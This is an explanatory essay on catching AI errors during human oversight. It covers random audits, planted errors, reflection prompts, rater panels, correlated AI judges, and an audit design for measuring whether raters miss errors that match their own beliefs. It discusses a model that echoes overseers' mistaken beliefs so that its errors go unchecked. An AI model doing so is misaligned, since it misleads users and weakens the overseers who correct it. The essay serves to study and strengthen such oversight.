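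Random audits need large samples to find rare errors. If 1% of outputs are wrong, an audit of 300 still has a 5% chance of finding no errors. More common problems show up in much smaller samples. In the earlier example, 4.5% of the answers that the overseer agreed with were wrong when the model was independent, and about 20% were wrong when it echoed the overseer half the time. A random audit of 50 such answers would find six or more errors about 95% of the time with the echoing model and less than 3% of the time with the independent one.

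An auditor may share the overseer's mistaken belief, so the auditor has to look up the claim in an independent source even when it seems obviously true.

### Planting known errors

Developers can also insert errors into outputs that overseers are likely to agree with, and count how many the overseers catch. Airports do something similar with Threat Image Projection, which adds fictitious weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags and gives screeners immediate feedback when they spot one. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the share of planted flaws that reviewers of AI work miss.

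Planted errors might also improve detection, since people miss more targets when targets are rare. AISI raises a similar concern about auditors who see a stream of AI work that is nearly all fine. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among similar shapes, and only 10% of ordinary trials contained one. Adding 50 trials with a known T, followed by feedback, helped them find more Ts in the ordinary trials without increasing false alarms.

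But the benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. Eye tracking showed that people were drawn to items that shared features with the planted targets, but didn't inspect more items. Similarly, raters who often see planted errors in dates might get better at checking dates but no better at checking police procedure.

Planting targets can also make people report more of everything. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared screening by two people with screening by one person who also saw many images with planted targets. In the version with simulated tumours, people who saw the planted targets found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and the study found no convincing evidence that they were better at telling tumours from harmless shapes. Only 14 people did the initial screening, so the study could have missed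 a modest improvement. Planting targets lowered the bar for reporting a problem, which may be worth doing if a missed error is far worse than a false alarm.

Planted errors also have to look real. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* reports that airport screeners recognise some of the images as artificial, and that others show weapons in places too obvious for a terrorist to choose. In AI outputs, an error that clashes with the surrounding text would test only whether overseers are paying any attention. Developers must also remove every planted error before the output reaches a user or the ratings enter a training set.

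### Prompting people to look for the other side

Reminding overseers to be objective doesn't tell them how. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested a more specific prompt in two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. They got people to consider the opposite possibility, either by telling them to or with materials that made it more noticeable. Both methods reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

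The instruction takes almost no effort to give, so it is worth trying with overseers. But the experiments measured bias in people's judgements, not how many factual errors they caught. The opposite is also not always clear. A rater who considers the opposite of a 24-hour wait may imagine a 48-hour wait and never question whether there is a wait at all.

The timing of the prompt matters too. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) describes a design that prompts ophthalmologists to consider the opposite when they find no abnormality but the AI does. If the doctor and the AI miss the same abnormality, the prompt doesn't appear. Yet the same researchers had observed that ophthalmologists spent less time on images the AI labelled green, even though they knew it looked for only a limited number of clinical signs. Showing the prompt in a random share of cases would cover some where the doctor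 and the AI agree.

Other interfaces make people think before they can accept an answer. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient that had the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI was right 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click a button, make their own choice or wait 30 seconds before seeing them. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient.

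| | Suggestion shown at once | Forced reflection | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| On all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forced reflection more than tripled people's accuracy when the AI was wrong, but they would still have done much better on those questions without the AI. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies they made somewhat worse use of the AI's correct suggestions. When people also had to choose the best replacement, forced reflection significantly reduced the damage from wrong suggestions only for people who enjoy thinking hard. People tended to do best on the questions the AI got wrong when they used the systems they liked and trusted least, so an interface chosen for user satisfaction may be the wrong one for oversight.

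A later test was less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts, some with deliberate errors. One group first identified the assumptions behind the plan, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. None of the first three groups accepted significantly fewer faulty drafts than the fourth.

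The study's figures on accuracy also conflict. In the raw data, people who identified assumptions were the most accurate of the four groups. After statistical adjustment for participants and tasks, they were the least accurate, and significantly worse than the unprompted group. The adjustment reversed the order of all four groups and made faulty drafts seem easier to judge than sound ones. A coding error could explain the reversal, so it isn't clear whether the questions about assumptions helped or hurt.

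Neither study reports separate results for AI answers that matched what people already thought. Someone who makes their own choice first may simply feel confirmed when the AI gives the same answer.

### When more raters help

Pooling several raters' verdicts can correct individual mistakes. According to a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, if an odd number $n$ of raters vote independently and each is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

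$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $k$ raters are right, and the sum covers every case in which those raters are a majority. With nine raters who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time. But suppose 70% of raters believe in the 24-hour rule and vote accordingly. Each rater then has a 30% chance of being right, and the majority of nine is right 10% of the time. Adding raters brings that figure closer to zero.

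Average accuracy can hide the problem. If one question in ten involves such a misconception and raters are right 70% of the time on the rest, a single rater scores 66% and a panel of nine scores 82%. The developer sees a large improvement, even though the error rate on questions involving misconceptions has risen from 70% to 90%.

Raters' errors can also be correlated for reasons unrelated to belief. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters who work under the same stressful conditions may come to prefer the same kinds of answers. In their example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. Adding more raters wouldn't remove a preference they all shared. The example is hypothetical, because nobody has measured this correlation among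 RLHF raters. Evidence from visual search is more direct. Chen and Howe cite earlier work showing that when one person misses a target, a second person tends to miss it too.

AI judges have the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, how pairs of sentences were logically related. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly

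$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\phi}$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. On the main dataset that correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model (71.8%) and far below the 94% expected if they had erred independently. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Across four datasets, the reliable methods of reweighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and expected accuracy.

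Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on similar tasks. But Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the most common choice among 100 human annotators. A misconception held by most of them would have counted as correct, so the comparison can't show that people are better at judging errors that fit their existing beliefs.

Giving confident raters more weight helps if they are right more often, as they were in Carro and colleagues' debate experiment. AISI lists two versions to test, one that discounts a rater's hesitant choices and one that discounts raters who judge their own accuracy poorly. But people who hold a misconception may be the most certain. Suppose that two raters are 90% sure of the 24-hour rule and three are 60% sure that there is no rule. In a simple vote, the right answer wins by three to two. If each vote is weighted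 by the logarithm of its odds, the wrong answer wins by 4.4 points to 1.2.

Developers can also choose panel members whose beliefs differ. If 70% of raters believe in the 24-hour rule, three raters picked at random will all believe in it 34% of the time. If at least one of the three has recorded a different answer, the panel will start out divided. The developer should then look up the rule, because a vote could still go two to one in favour of the error. Selecting members by nationality or politics is a poor substitute unless those groups disagree on the question, and no selection will help if everyone available has the same belief.

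### An audit that measures the problem directly

Developers could run an audit to test whether raters are more likely to miss errors they agree with. Some weeks before the audit, raters would answer a long list of factual questions, including many that people often get wrong, and someone would establish the right answers from independent sources. AI outputs on the same questions would later appear among the raters' ordinary work, and software would record how long the raters spend, what they search for and which links they open.

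| What the rater answered earlier | What the output says | Type of output |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer | The same wrong answer | Congenial and wrong |
| A wrong answer | A different wrong answer | Not congenial and wrong |
| A wrong answer | The right answer | Not congenial and correct |
| The right answer | The right answer | Congenial and correct |

The most important comparison is between the first two rows, where chance decides which wrong answer a mistaken rater sees. The two wrong answers should be about equally plausible to someone with no opinion, which developers can test on other raters. The rows with correct outputs show whether raters who catch more errors also reject more good work. A rater who believes a wrong answer can't also agree with the right one, so the last row has to use questions that raters got right, which makes comparisons with that row less well controlled.

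Suppose that raters catch 60% of the uncongenial errors and 45% of the congenial ones. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[0.60 \times 0.40 + 0.45 \times 0.55\big]}{(0.60 - 0.45)^2} \approx 170$$

judgements of wrong outputs. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen significance level and power. If the true gap were only five points, from 60% to 55%, each group would need about 1,530.

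These judgements have to be independent. If each rater judges ten wrong outputs in a group and the correlation between one rater's results is 0.1, the number of judgements needed rises from 170 to about 320. The audit should also cover dozens of misconceptions, since 170 judgements on the 24-hour rule would show little about any other belief.

The activity logs would show whether raters put less effort into checking errors that fit their views. To test whether this is why they miss those errors, developers could require half of the raters in each group to open an independent source before deciding. Detecting whether this requirement eliminates a 15-point gap takes about 340 judgements in each of the four resulting groups. If the gap remained, raters' scores on the initial questions would help to show whether they were applying too low a standard or relying on a good prior belief. For this,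 the list would also have to include a representative sample of the questions they normally judge.

### The cost of checking agreement

Checking agreeing answers as often as disagreeing ones can waste effort. In the earlier example with an independent model, 404 checks caught 62 errors when most of the checks went to disagreements. With the same number of checks, the overseer could check all 340 disagreeing answers and a random 64 of the agreeing ones. This would catch about 73 errors, and the random sample would be large enough to reveal an echoing model. Checking agreeing answers as often as the rest is worthwhile only if the sampled ones turn out to be wrong about as often.

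A greater danger is rewarding disagreement for its own sake. If an overseer is right 70% of the time on questions with two possible answers, a model that always contradicts them is right only 30% of the time. Penalising agreement during training carries the same risk when the user is right. Developers should therefore use agreement to help decide which outputs to check, and base the reward on what the checks find.

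The same goes for paying raters. A bonus for every error reported, with no penalty for false alarms, makes it profitable to reject everything. If developers plant errors only in outputs that match raters' views, raters may learn to distrust any answer they agree with. Raters would have less reason to do either if developers planted errors equally often in other outputs and also paid for correct approvals.
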